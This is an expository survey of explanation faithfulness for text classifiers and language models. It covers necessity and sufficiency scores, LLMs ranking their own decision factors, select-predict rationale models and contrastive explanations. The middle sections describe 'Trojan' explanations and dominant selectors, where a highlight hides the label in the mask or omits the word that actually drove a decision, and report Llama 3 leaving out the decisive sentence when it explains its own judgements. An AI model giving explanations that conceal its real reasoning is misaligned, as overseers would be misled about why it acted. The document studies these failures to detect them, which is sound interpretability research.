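Balkır and colleagues use a language model to replace words, so that the altered sentences remain fluent. They estimate how necessary "women" is by blanking out groups of words that include it, filling the gaps, and counting how often the label changes. They estimate how sufficient it is by keeping "women", altering other words, and counting how often the label stays the same. They trained the gap-filling model only on text without hate speech, because otherwise the word "women" might have prompted it to write something hateful, and the classifier would have reacted to that instead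 of to the word.

The two scores can distinguish two faults in hate speech detectors that a single importance score can't. A detector that treats the name of a group as sufficient for hate speech is likely to flag harmless sentences that mention the group, while one that treats the name as unnecessary is likely to flag abuse of things that are not protected groups, such as cauliflower.

Common attribution methods do not reliably find the words that are necessary or sufficient for a model's output. Mothilal and colleagues tested two of these methods on income and credit data. SHAP approximates Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for slightly altered inputs. The top-ranked features were often neither necessary nor sufficient. On two of the three main datasets, changing features outside the top three reversed the decision more often than changing any one of the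 top three. However, the data were tables, not texts, and a group of many features has more ways to reverse a decision than a single feature does. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) also found cases where LIME or SHAP ranked features differently from a ranking by necessity or sufficiency.

### Factors that language models name

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) applied the same two tests to large language models that explain their own decisions. The models gave a decision and named, in order, the three factors from a fixed list that had influenced it most. They didn't highlight words, but a list of top factors can be read in the same two ways as highlighted words.

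The study tested three Claude models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort, for a total of eight configurations. In the first task, a model read one of 100 invented client profiles with 18 fields, such as age and financial goals, and recommended one of 13 financial advisors. In the second, it rated the risk of 100 invented prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as profanity or an attempt to extract data.

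To measure necessity, the researchers changed one factor and left everything else alone. They replaced a client's field with a very different valid value, or deleted a risky passage. To measure sufficiency, they kept one factor and removed the others, but left the list of advisors or the ordinary request in place. They ran each altered input three times and calculated:

PN(w) = share of valid runs in which M(x without w) ≠ y

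PS(w) = share of valid runs in which M(x with only w) = y

Here M is the model, y its original decision and w the factor. This PS differs from Pearl's because it keeps a factor that was already present and removes the others, whereas Pearl's adds a factor to cases that lacked both the factor and the outcome.

The researchers then compared each model's own ranking of its three factors with the measured scores, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. They also recorded how often a factor that the model had left out scored higher than the weakest one it had named:

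| Average over the eight models | Advisor recommendation | Prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated ranking with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of stated ranking with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Stronger factor left out, by necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Stronger factor left out, by sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The stated rankings carry some information, but a reader could not rely on them under either interpretation. Average correlations varied widely between models, from 0.014 to 0.755.

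The omissions in the advisor task were less serious than they looked, because the models mostly left out factors about as influential as the ones they named. The three named factors had an average necessity of 0.584, and the three strongest unnamed ones averaged 0.561. Each comparison set the highest-scoring of 15 unnamed factors against the lowest-scoring of three named ones, and each score came from three runs, so the unnamed factor would sometimes score higher by chance. The risk prompts contained at most four risky passages, so the models had little to omit.

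As GPT-5.4's reasoning effort rose from none to high, the share of advisor explanations that left out a more sufficient factor fell from 76% to 40%. The order of the named factors did not improve as steadily.

The same three factors often ranked differently by necessity than by sufficiency, which may be the most important result for anyone who reads a list of top factors. The average correlation between the two orders ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 across models in the advisor task, and from 0.38 to 0.87 for prompt risk. The models had instructions to consider both whether changing a factor would change the outcome and whether the factor alone would determine it, and then to give one ranking, but no single ranking can match both orders when they conflict.

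The scores also depend on how the text is altered, as they did for single words. In a check on two of the Claude models, replacing the top-ranked risky passage with one from a contrasting category changed the rating 70.6% of the time, compared with 31.1% when the replacement was of the same kind. So anyone who calls a factor necessary also needs to specify what would have been there instead. Pawar and colleagues did not test how people understood the explanations.

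### Do people prefer necessary reasons?

If most people preferred one reading, designers could build highlights for it. Amgoud and Cooper conclude that necessary reasons, when they exist, "seem more compatible with human preferences than sufficient reasons". They cite cognitive science research for the view that people like short explanations, and argue that necessary reasons are more compact, but they did not ask any users. In their example, a classifier recommends the beach when the weather is hot. One necessary reason, the heat, covers every change of temperature that would alter the recommendation, while their list of sufficient reasons has eight entries.

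Their terms also differ from the ones used for highlights. By a sufficient reason they mean something absent that would have changed the decision, such as the higher income that would have got a rejected applicant the loan. A highlight can't mark what is not in the text, so their comparison has little bearing on whether readers prefer to see the words that were necessary for a label or the words that were enough for it.

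The assumption about brevity is also doubtful. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, Aryal and Keane (2026) showed 15 people pairs of explanations for loan decisions. The shorter explanation said something like "even if you asked for $65k you would be successful", and the longer one added a reason, such as a fair credit score. Participants judged the longer one more useful in 69% of cases where the bank had accepted the application and 80% of cases where it had refused. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed ratings of 30 explanations by 196 people, after excluding ten others. Satisfaction rose with completeness and was largely unrelated to complexity, although people disliked explanations they found far too simple or far too complex.

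Which explanations people prefer may depend mainly on what they want to do. Kenny and Huang (2023), in *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, asked 15 people to rate the usefulness of two kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. "If only" explanations describe a change that would reverse the decision, which makes them close to necessity. "Even if" explanations describe a change that would not affect the decision, which makes them close to sufficiency. After a refusal, "if only" explanations scored 4.53 and "even if" explanations 2.60. After an acceptance, "even if" explanations scored higher, at 3.60 to 2.33. A refused applicant wants to know what to change, and an accepted one may want to know how much more they could ask for.

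All of these studies used written explanations of tabular data, and all but the one by Domnich and colleagues were small. They measured which explanations people liked or found useful, not what people took the explanations to mean. Someone who would prefer to know which words were necessary might still read a highlight as showing which words were sufficient.

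## Accurate highlights that mislead in select-predict models

Even when a model decides from the highlighted words alone, its highlights can be accurate by the field's usual standard and still give readers a false picture of how it reached its decision. A designer can build such a model to try to settle in advance what a highlight means, which would seem to guarantee that readers are right to treat the highlighted words as sufficient for the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020, in a paper published in a journal the following year, that this guarantee is much weaker than it looks.

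### Why these highlights counted as faithful

A select-predict model works in two steps:

m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x)

The selector m_s produces a binary mask that selects words from the text x, and the predictor m_p makes its decision from those words alone. Researchers accepted such highlights as faithful because the highlighted words were provably the predictor's only input.

Jacovi and Goldberg examined three designs. Lei and colleagues trained the selector and predictor together in 2016. Yes-or-no choices have no gradient, so they sampled selections at random and reinforced those that led to low error, but this made training unstable. Bastings and colleagues replaced this method in 2019 with a smooth approximation that ordinary gradient training can handle. Jain, Pinter and colleagues introduced the third design, FRESH, in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020). FRESH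 trains one model on full texts, uses that model's attention or gradients to score the words, and then trains a separate classifier on only the top-scoring words.

The scores in FRESH need not be faithful to the first model. Jain and colleagues still call the resulting highlights faithful, by which they mean faithful to the final classifier. Faithfulness in this sense does not explain why the classifier received those words.

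Jacovi and Goldberg consider three uses of highlights. Someone who disputes a decision may object that the model ignored a passage, or that the marked words do not justify the result. A developer may want to know whether the model picked the wrong words or drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones. Someone who wants advice may trust the model more if the marked words look relevant. All three uses assume that the selector only picks words and the predictor makes the decision.

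Researchers still build models this way. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, describe the design as a mainstream approach to interpretable language processing, and others have extended it to images and graphs. Most of the text models are small classifiers. On beer and hotel reviews, Liu and colleagues' model matched human annotators' word choices about as well as Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose language model. Researchers also use FRESH to compare attribution methods, by training a classifier on the words each method ranks highest.

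### Trojan explanations

Suppose a selector reads a whole review and classifies it as positive or negative. It could then highlight the first word if the review is positive and the first two words if it is negative, and the predictor would only have to count the highlighted words. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) use this example in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* and point out that the model would be as accurate as an ordinary classifier, because its selector contains one.

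Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. The highlight carries information in a way its reader would not expect. The selector can encode the label in the pattern of marks or in some arbitrary feature of the marked words, for example by marking commas for one label and full stops for another. It can also leave out anything that points to the other labels, so that the predictor falls back on a default.

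A mask can easily hold such a code. The nine-word film review from the first section has 512 possible masks, and a code for two labels needs only two of them. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that such a code can be the optimal solution when selector and predictor train together, with a penalty that grows as the selector marks more features. If the input fully determines the label, and there are no more labels than features, the optimal selector marks at most one feature and encodes the label in its position. They also showed a model that classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy although its selector passed on only one pixel of each image.

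A single pixel is obviously a poor explanation of a digit, but a highlight can look reasonable and still hide how the decision was made. In another example from Zheng and colleagues, the selector classifies the whole review and then marks the three most positive or most negative words to match its answer. The reader sees those words but knows nothing about the classifier that made the decision.

To test whether real models could be using such codes, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a second network to predict each model's decisions from the mask without the words. They gave another network only the numbers of punctuation marks, capital letters and tokens in the highlighted text. The table shows the results for IMDB, a set of film reviews with two labels, and AG News, a set of news stories with four topics. A dash means training did not converge.

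| Accuracy in predicting the model's decision | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 25% |
| Mask alone, Lei and colleagues' design | 69.11% | 41.4% |
| Mask alone, Bastings and colleagues' design | – | 42.4% |
| Mask alone, FRESH | 54.23% | 35.35% |
| Counts from the full text | 51.22% | 41.39% |
| Counts from marked text, Lei and colleagues' design | 57.83% | 46.83% |
| Counts from marked text, Bastings and colleagues' design | – | 47.69% |
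| Counts from marked text, FRESH | 52.46% | 43.29% |

Across six datasets, the mask alone beat chance in every case where training converged, though once by only 0.12 percentage points. Counts from the marked text always predicted decisions better than the same counts from the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not prove that the predictors use these signals, but they conclude that nothing in the design rules this out.

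### Innocent patterns and hidden codes

A mask can predict the label even if the selector hasn't learned to encode the label in it. If reviewers who like a film tend to save their praise for the last sentence, a selector that just marks opinion words will mark later words in positive reviews. Angry reviews may contain more opinion words to mark. The mask also reveals the length of the text, which may vary with the topic.

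The AG News results fit this kind of explanation fairly well. Counts from the full stories predicted 41.39% of decisions, so the form of a news story reveals a lot about its topic even without a selector. The mask-only results were hardly any better, at most 42.4%. The IMDB result is harder to explain this way, because counts from the full reviews were barely better than chance, while the masks from Lei and colleagues' design reached 69.11%. But the number and position of opinion words marked for their meaning might still account for the difference.

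Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, offer a way to separate the two possibilities. They ask whether the selector's choice says anything about the label beyond what the marked words themselves say. Let x_v = a mean that the words a stand at the positions v, and let E_v = 1 if the selector marks exactly those positions. The explanation is "encoding" if, for some of the highlights that the selector produces, the label y still depends on E_v once the words are known:

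y is not independent of E_v, given x_v = a

Suppose half of all reviews that contain a comma are positive, but the selector marks the comma only in reviews it classifies as positive. The probability of a positive label is 0.5 given a comma, but nearly 1 given a marked comma if the selector classifies accurately. The extra information comes from the selector's choice, so the explanation is encoding. By contrast, if the marks fall late in positive reviews only because the praise does, their positions predict the label but add no information beyond the marked words. The mask-only test can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't compare the mask with the content of the words.

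A predictor learns readily from meaningless fragments. Liu and colleagues trained one on a randomly selected 10% of each beer review, and it classified about 95% of the training reviews correctly. A classifier trained on full reviews classified only about 58% correctly from the same fragments, so they contained little real opinion. However, the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had largely memorised noise. A working Trojan explanation also needs a selector that supplies the same signal consistently. In one example, which Liu and colleagues describe as cherry-picked, a trained selector marked only a full stop in a positive review.

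Their remedy adds an attacker that searches each review for words that will make the predictor give the wrong label. The predictor then learns to treat those words as uninformative. The attacker succeeded very often before this change and only about half the time afterwards. Some of its early successes may not have shown a fault in the predictor, since a positive review can contain real criticism for an attacker to select.

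In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) provide cleaner evidence from models that treat a text as a graph of words. They added one comma and one full stop to every film review in a dataset, so that neither mark could indicate the reviewer's opinion. They then trained three models to highlight punctuation instead of opinion words. The models were still 82–83% accurate, compared with 83–84% after normal training, so their selectors must have used the rest of the text and passed the answer on through the punctuation.

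Such a code can also arise without anyone planting it. When Azzolin and colleagues trained the same three designs normally, but with settings that favoured short highlights, one often marked punctuation and common function words, another consistently marked emotional words, and the third marked the entire text. Hidden codes are therefore a risk of select-predict models but not inevitable, and developers do not control which outcome they get.

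The usual checks can miss the problem. One standard test hides everything outside the highlight and checks whether the label stays the same. It rejected only 8% of the explanations from one of the models trained to mark punctuation, because when only a full stop is left, the selector can mark it again and the predictor will repeat its answer. Azzolin and colleagues propose a test that keeps the marked part and restores varying amounts of the rest, which is close to the stricter kind of sufficiency in the previous section. Their test rejected 54% of the same model's explanations.

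### The dominant selector

A selector can also control the decision by passing on a word that looks like a perfectly good reason. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented review:

> Interesting movie about the history of **Iran**, only **disappointed** that it's so short.

The model wrongly labels the review negative and highlights only "disappointed", but its selector reacted to "Iran". In this example, "Iran" is a more reliable sign of a negative review than "disappointed", since people also write "not disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the label positive. The selector passes "disappointed" to the predictor instead because it has learned to imitate human highlights, and people would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason.

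Suppose, for example, that 60% of reviews containing "disappointed" are negative, rising to 90% when they also contain "Iran". If the selector marks "disappointed" only when "Iran" is also present, 90% of the reviews where it does so are negative. The predictor can then use what "Iran" indicates about the label without receiving the word. By Puli and colleagues' definition this is encoding, because the selector's choice raises the probability of a negative label from 60% to 90%.

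The reader of this highlight will think the model made an innocent mistake about the word "disappointed". Jacovi and Goldberg write that the model has an incentive to lie, but this can happen without any intention to deceive, because training rewards selections that resemble the annotators' and lead to correct labels. Marking "disappointed" does both.

Jacovi and Goldberg did not measure how often this happens, but Jethani and colleagues later found a similar problem. Jointly trained selectors tend to leave out features that determine which other features matter. In their example, a patient has chest pain, and a heart scan is the best guide to the patient's risk if a blood test for heart injury is abnormal. If the test is normal, a chest X-ray may be the best guide. A selector can use the blood test to choose which image to mark and leave the test itself unmarked, although it influenced every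 decision.

Puli and colleagues found the same kind of omission when they asked Llama 3, a language model from 2024, to explain its judgements of artificial film reviews. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. The researchers told the model to list every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of the reviews, the model listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the closing sentence, which determined which adjective applied. Llama 3 is not a select-predict model, so the problem also occurs in other designs.

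### Lower accuracy

Select-predict models are often less accurate than models that use the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg collected results for the three designs on nine datasets and found that errors rose by 0% to 199%, where 199% means about three times as many errors. On IMDB film reviews, errors rose by 22% with Lei and colleagues' design and 15% with FRESH.

This loss does not always occur. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023), a FRESH classifier scored 97.1 on Yelp reviews, slightly above the 96.9 of a model that used the full text. But high accuracy does not show that the highlights can be trusted. One of Azzolin and colleagues' models classified handwritten digits with about 42% accuracy after normal training and 95% after they trained it to signal its answer through background pixels.

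Jacovi and Goldberg count the loss of accuracy as a third failure because people can highlight their reasons without making worse decisions, and readers may expect the same of a model. This problem seems different from the other two, because lower accuracy makes a model less useful but does not give anyone a false idea of how it reached a decision.

### Eight claims about a highlight

To explain what had gone wrong, Jacovi and Goldberg listed eight claims that a reader might infer from a highlight. They think readers could reasonably infer the first six and are unlikely to infer the last two.

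| Claim | Reading | What a select-predict model allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The marked words support the decision | Evidence | The predictor may respond to the mask, whatever the words say |
| 2. The model marked them after deciding | Evidence | The design puts selection first |
| 3. They are sufficient for the decision | Evidence and summary | They may be sufficient only because the selector chose them |
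| 4. The choice of words did not depend on the decision | Summary | The selector may choose words to produce a decision |
| 5. The model marked them before deciding | Summary | The selector may have decided first |
| 6. They include all the information behind the decision | Summary | A word like "Iran" may go unmarked |
| 7. The pattern of marks is enough for the predictor | Neither | This can be true |
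| 8. The marked words explain nothing | Neither | This can be true |

The summary and evidence readings have the same third claim but contradict each other on the order of events, so no model could satisfy all six claims at once.

Select-predict models come closest to the summary reading. But the selector trains on the same task as the predictor, so it can learn to make the decision itself. The model may then really be "predict-select-predict", with the second prediction only repeating the first. Jacovi and Goldberg say that a selector with no access to the task could produce a true summary, but that no model at the time had one. They prefer the reverse order, in which the model first decides from the full text and a selector then looks for words that lead to the same decision.

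They are a little too strict about the third claim. In one sense, a select-predict model always satisfies it, because the predictor did produce the label from the marked words. But the design can't guarantee that the meaning of the words was enough. In the Iran example, "disappointed" would be weaker evidence in a review where the selector had no hidden reason to mark it.

Zheng and colleagues agree that the selector causes the problem but, unlike Jacovi and Goldberg, want selection to come first. They want a selector that people can understand and that gathers evidence without favouring any answer. They also object to testing a model on text with some words masked, as Jacovi and Goldberg's alternative does, because such text is unlike the model's normal input and may produce arbitrary answers.

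Their experiments suggest that existing selectors are far from this ideal, because harmless rewording changes the highlights too much. They replaced single words in film reviews with synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". When the label stayed the same, the highlight still changed in 22.6% of cases with Lei and colleagues' design and 33.5% with Bastings and colleagues' design. In the latter, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced.

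Zheng and colleagues also tested whether people could learn how a selector behaved. Graduate students who knew machine learning studied ten of a model's selections, then tried to match highlights to the original and reworded versions of sentences. They matched 45 of 80 pairs correctly, and guessing would give about 40. The study was small, and the task was hard because the sentences differed by one word. Still, it shows that these readers could not check whether the selector was merely gathering evidence.

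### Aligned faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness is not enough. Their definition has two parts:

- A method counts as faithful when what it conveys about the causes of a model's decision is accurate.
- A faithful method is also human-aligned when both it and the model "adhere to the social attribution of intent" that people make when they see the explanation.

An explanation is misaligned if it conveys information about causes in one way while its reader extracts it in another. In a Trojan explanation, for instance, the mask carries the answer while the reader looks at the words. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest expressing a reader's expectations as limits on what the model may do at each step. They treat alignment as a matter of degree in their introduction, but their definition provides no way to measure partial alignment.

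The definition depends on knowing what readers expect, but Jacovi and Goldberg did not ask readers what they expect. They derived the eight claims and the two broad readings by argument. The list is plausible, but it can't show how common each reading is, whether readers hold one consistently, or whether they have any view about the order of events. Some readers may think only that the highlighted words mattered.

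Readers who do have clear expectations may disagree, so the same highlight could be aligned for someone who reads it as a summary and misaligned for someone who reads it as evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that expectations depend on the task and the use, but they do not say whose expectations should count when a display has many users. Liu and colleagues treat select-predict highlights as explanations of how texts relate to labels in a dataset, not of a particular model's output, so someone debugging a model may expect something the highlights were never meant to provide.

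The definition also makes alignment easier when readers expect less. A Trojan explanation would be aligned for an engineer who knew that one mark meant "positive" and two meant "negative". That engineer would find it more useful than anyone else would, but still couldn't learn from it why the selector chose that answer. Alignment therefore can't be the only standard for a good explanation.

Designers can probably influence what people read into a model's chain of causes, although Jacovi and Goldberg write that designers control only the chain itself. For example, a designer could add a line above the text explaining when and how the model chose the highlighted words. Some readers would ignore or misunderstand it, but others might change their expectations, and adding the line would be much easier than changing the model.

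A deeper objection is that Trojan explanations and dominant selectors may not require a new concept. The highlights are faithful only to the predictor. As an explanation of the whole model's output, a highlight that hides the selector's decision is unfaithful. Much of the later literature takes this view. Azzolin and colleagues call such explanations "unambiguously unfaithful", and Puli and colleagues define encoding without mentioning readers or their expectations. Liu and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg on social attribution, but their proposed remedy concerns statistical relations between words and labels. In 2022, Jacovi and other colleagues returned to how readers interpret explanations, proposing coherence as a standard.

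Attributed intent also matters less to the argument than its place in the definition suggests. Nearly all of the eight claims are about the order of events, what was sufficient, or what was left out. A reader who thinks of the model as a calculator could believe any of them.

Even so, aligned faithfulness covers some mistakes that a test for hidden codes would miss. Suppose a selector marks "refund" if the message contains it and "charged" otherwise. Given the message "refund charged" from the previous section, it marks "refund", and the predictor answers Billing. The mark is not a hidden code, because the selector would have marked "refund" whatever else the message contained. But a reader who concludes that the message needed the word "refund" to reach Billing is wrong, because without it the selector would have marked "charged" and the predictor would still have answered Billing.

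## Building highlights that support a stated reading

A designer can't dictate how people read a highlight, but can choose one reading and build a system for which it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg chose the evidence reading, in which the marked words back up a decision that the model has already made. Their design, predict-select-verify, reverses the order of a select-predict model:

1. The predictor decides from the full text x, so c = m_p(x).
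2. The selector picks a highlight h.
3. The predictor sees only the highlighted words and must reach the same decision, m_p(h ⊙ x) = c. Otherwise the selector has to pick other words.

Jacovi and Goldberg say this guarantees the first three of the eight claims in the previous section: the words support the decision, the model marked them after deciding, and they are sufficient for it. They don't claim it guarantees that nothing else mattered, and it doesn't.

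The new order solves some problems. The selector can't cause a decision that the predictor has already made. The two parts can't develop a code as long as the predictor never trains on the selector's choices. The selection also can't make the model less accurate, because the decision comes from the full text.

### Testing the guarantee on "Iran"

Words that are enough to produce a label on their own may not have driven the decision on the full text. In the previous section's review, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short," the select-predict model reacted to "Iran" but highlighted "disappointed". Suppose a classifier instead adds up weights, with +2 for "interesting", −3 for "Iran", −1 for "disappointed" and 0 for every other word, and labels a review negative if the total is below zero.

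| What the classifier sees | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The full review | −2 | Negative |
| The full review with "Hawaii" instead of "Iran" | +1 | Positive |
| The full review without "disappointed" | −1 | Negative |
| "Disappointed" alone | −1 | Negative |
| "Iran" alone | −3 | Negative |

"Disappointed" passes the check, although deleting it from the review would not have changed the label. "Iran" passes too, and the three steps don't specify which of them the selector should show. A selector that imitates human highlights would still leave out "Iran", and the reader would still think the model had made an innocent mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg write that dominant selectors are "impossible" in this design. This is true in that the selector no longer determines the decision, but the highlight can still be misleading.

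A designer could also check that deleting the highlighted words from the full text changes the label. "Disappointed" fails this check and "Iran" passes. Adding the check would make the highlight necessary as well as sufficient, but highlights would be longer when a text contains several good reasons for the same label.

Even the claim that the highlighted words support the decision is shaky, because a classifier has to give some label when the text contains nothing useful. The message classifier used earlier labels a blank message Praise. It also labels "thanks for everything" Praise, and a highlight on "for" passes the check, as would a highlight on any other word. To show that the highlighted words support the label, the designer would also have to show that they favour it more than a blank text does.

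Jacovi and Goldberg recognise part of this problem. They say even their own design would make a highlight on "nice" too trivial to explain a positive verdict on a long, mixed review. They also cite a 2018 experiment by Feng and colleagues, who removed words step by step and found that models kept their answers even when surprisingly little of the input was left.

### Judging a model on partly hidden text

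The check in step 3 means little if the predictor handles incomplete text badly, as Zheng and colleagues objected. To address this, Jacovi and Goldberg use a model such as BERT, which was already trained on incomplete text by filling in hidden words. While training it for the task, they also show it texts with randomly chosen words highlighted and the rest hidden. Because the random choices carry no information about the label, the predictor can't learn to treat the choice of words as a code for it.

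This makes blanks familiar, but it doesn't ensure that the model treats a word the same way in partial and full texts. If the partial texts keep the labels of the full ones, the model learns to predict the most likely label from whatever words remain. Suppose 60% of reviews containing "disappointed" are negative. The best prediction from that word alone is "negative", even if the word barely affects the model's prediction for the whole review. So the check shows what the model would predict from the highlighted words alone, which is weaker than showing how it used them in the full text.

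Later work has tried other ways around the problem. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a gentler test that blanks out only some of the numbers representing each word, and fewer of them for words with high importance scores. But the test needs graded scores. With a yes-or-no highlight, it is the same as hiding every unmarked word.

The self-explaining networks that Bassan and colleagues trained in 2025 closely resemble predict-select-verify. One network outputs both a label and a set of words, then processes the text again with the other words masked. Training penalises the network when the second label differs from the first. For one negative film review, "don't" and "off" were enough to keep the label when a mask replaced the other words. When random words filled the gaps instead, the network marked longer phrases, such as "wandering off the TV" and "really hard", because the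 random words might have pushed the label towards positive.

### Finding what outweighed the reader's evidence

Many highlights can pass the check, so the selector needs a way to choose a helpful one. Jacovi and Goldberg base the choice on the user's foil, a different label ĉ that the user expected. After seeing the decision c, the user names ĉ and marks the words h that they think support it. The predictor then labels those words alone.

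If it doesn't answer ĉ, the user learns that the model does not treat the words as enough for ĉ. If it does, the method looks for the smallest addition h_Δ that brings back the original decision:

h_c = argmin |h + h_Δ|, subject to |h_Δ| > 0 and m_p((h + h_Δ) ⊙ x) = c

The display shows h in one style and h_Δ in another, and can be read as "your words did count towards ĉ, but together with these others they gave c". In the paper's numbered summary, the search starts when m_p(h ⊙ x) ≠ ĉ, and the journal version repeats this. This condition must be a misprint, because the surrounding text gives the opposite one, and in every example the predictor outputs ĉ from the user's words.

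The invented classifier labels the message "refund charged late" as Billing. Somebody in the delivery department expected Delivery and marks "late". The classifier does label "late" alone as Delivery. Adding only "refund" or only "charged" still gives Delivery, but adding both brings back Billing, so both appear as the addition. If the user's foil is Praise, the procedure stops at once whichever words they mark, because every combination of the three words gives Billing or Delivery.

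Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an automatic version for when the user marks nothing. It can start from the longest highlight that still gives the foil:

h = argmax |h|, subject to m_p(h ⊙ x) = ĉ

For the delivery question, this starts from "charged late" or "refund late" and adds one word, while the manual version needed two. Both answers are correct, but a reader who sees only the second could easily think that "refund" alone outweighed "late".

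Their main example of the automatic version is a news story headlined "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit". The story says a software fault in new phones might reduce the company's earnings. The correct topic is Business, but the model chose Sci/Tech. With Business as the foil, the method showed that the model would have chosen correctly without the headline. Adding back any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" was enough to make it choose Sci/Tech again.

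This is useful to a developer, who now knows to look at how the model handles headlines, but it is less informative about the three words. "Siemens" also appears in the story itself, where it didn't stop the model from answering Business, so the name alone can't signal technology. And since any one of the three words was enough, deleting just one from the full text might well change nothing.

The starting point also makes single words look influential. If h is the longest highlight that gives Business, adding any omitted word must change the answer, since otherwise a longer highlight would also give Business. Jacovi and Goldberg name only three words from the headline, perhaps because the others led to a third topic or because the search did not consider every possible highlight.

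The search works by brute force, which limits it to short texts or small additions. Thirty unmarked words give 435 pairs to try, but over 140,000 sets of five. Jacovi and Goldberg picked their examples from the model's mistakes to illustrate the method and did not test whether readers understood the two-part highlights.

Another way to answer a contrastive question is to edit the text. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing* (2020) describes a method that searches for the smallest edit that changes the output to the foil. Unlike a highlight, an edit can add words that aren't in the text.

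### Scoring words against a foil

Later methods measure how much each word helped the model prefer the fact to the foil. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, worked with classifiers whose last layer multiplies an internal representation of the text, v, by a list of weights for each label. Subtracting the foil's weights from the fact's gives a direction u = w_fact − w_foil, and u·v is the fact's lead. They keep only the part of v that lies along this direction:

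C(v) = (u uᵀ / uᵀu) v

This discards whatever supports both labels equally and leaves the lead unchanged. To score a word, they mask it and compare the model's probabilities before (p) and after (q), ignoring all other labels:

δ = p_fact / (p_fact + p_foil) − q_fact / (q_fact + q_foil)

If a classifier gives "paralegal" a probability of 0.6 and "attorney" 0.3, then "paralegal" has 0.67 of their combined probability. If masking the word "she" makes the two probabilities equal, that share falls to 0.5, so "she" scores 0.17, the size of the drop.

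They tried this on a model that identifies people's professions from short biographies. About 90% of the paralegals in the data were women, so the model could use names and pronouns as a shortcut. Masking them in biographies labelled "paralegal" lowered that label's share against "attorney" by an average of 10.5 percentage points, but its share against "accountant" by only 1.2 points and against "composer" by 0.02. The contrastive scores show that these words mattered mainly for telling a paralegal from an attorney, whereas an ordinary highlight on "she" could have shown only that the pronoun mattered.

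They also compared ordinary and contrastive highlights on a few of another model's errors. The ordinary highlight usually matched the contrastive highlight for one particular foil, most often the correct label. This suggests that an ordinary highlight may explain why the model chose its label over a specific alternative, without showing which alternative, but a handful of examples can't establish that.

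*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) used foils to explain language models that write text. In one example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". A common gradient method marks "from" as the most important word. That is reasonable, because a verb after "from" needs to end in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the verb was "barking". When the foil is "crying", "dog" stands out, and when it is "walking", "stop" does.

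They adapted three existing methods. In the version based on deletion, q(y | x) is the model's output for token y, x₋ᵢ is the text without word i, and t and f are the chosen token and the foil:

S(i) = [q(t | x) − q(t | x₋ᵢ)] − [q(f | x) − q(f | x₋ᵢ)]

A word scores highly if deleting it reduces the model's output for the chosen token more than its output for the foil. The gradient versions use the gradient of the difference between these two outputs instead of the gradient of one output.

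To test the scores, Yin and Neubig used sentence pairs in which grammar determines which word is relevant. They averaged 1 divided by the rank of the top-scoring relevant word, so a perfect result is 1. In "Katherine can't help herself", for example, "Katherine" rules out "himself". For pairs like this one, making GPT-2's "gradient × input" scores contrastive raised the result from 0.47 to 0.79. Contrastive scores did better overall, but the same change could lower the result when the relevant word came immediately before the prediction. For sentences like "Phillip was lifting this mouse", where "this" comes right before "mouse", the result fell from 0.98 to 0.51. The ordinary method tends to mark the preceding word anyway, so it did well when that word was the relevant one.

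### Testing contrastive explanations on people

Yin and Neubig also ran a user study with ten graduate students in machine learning, who gave 4,000 answers in total. Each student saw 40 sentences for each of ten pairs of easily confused words, such as "actor" and "actress", and chose the word they thought GPT-2 had rated more likely. Yin and Neubig randomly assigned each student one type of explanation, or none, for each word pair. GPT-2 was wrong in half of the sentences, so students couldn't do well just by choosing the correct word.

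| Explanation shown | Students predicted GPT-2's choice | Students called it useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.00% | 62.12% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.62% | 63.88% |
| Deletion | 63.12% | 46.50% |
| Contrastive deletion | 64.62% | 64.88% |

After adjusting for differences between students and word pairs, contrastive explanations improved accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points over ordinary ones, with a p-value of 0.050, right at the usual threshold. It isn't clear which sentences the gain came from. The unadjusted averages went up for both methods only on sentences that GPT-2 got wrong, but after adjustment, accuracy improved only on those it got right.

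Students predicted GPT-2's output much better when it was right than when it was wrong. With no explanation, they scored 74.5% when it was right and 48.25% when it was wrong, and no type of explanation raised the second figure above 52.25%. They seem mostly to have chosen the word that made sense to them. Making the deletion method contrastive raised the share of explanations that students called useful by 18 points, but raised their accuracy by only 1.5 points.

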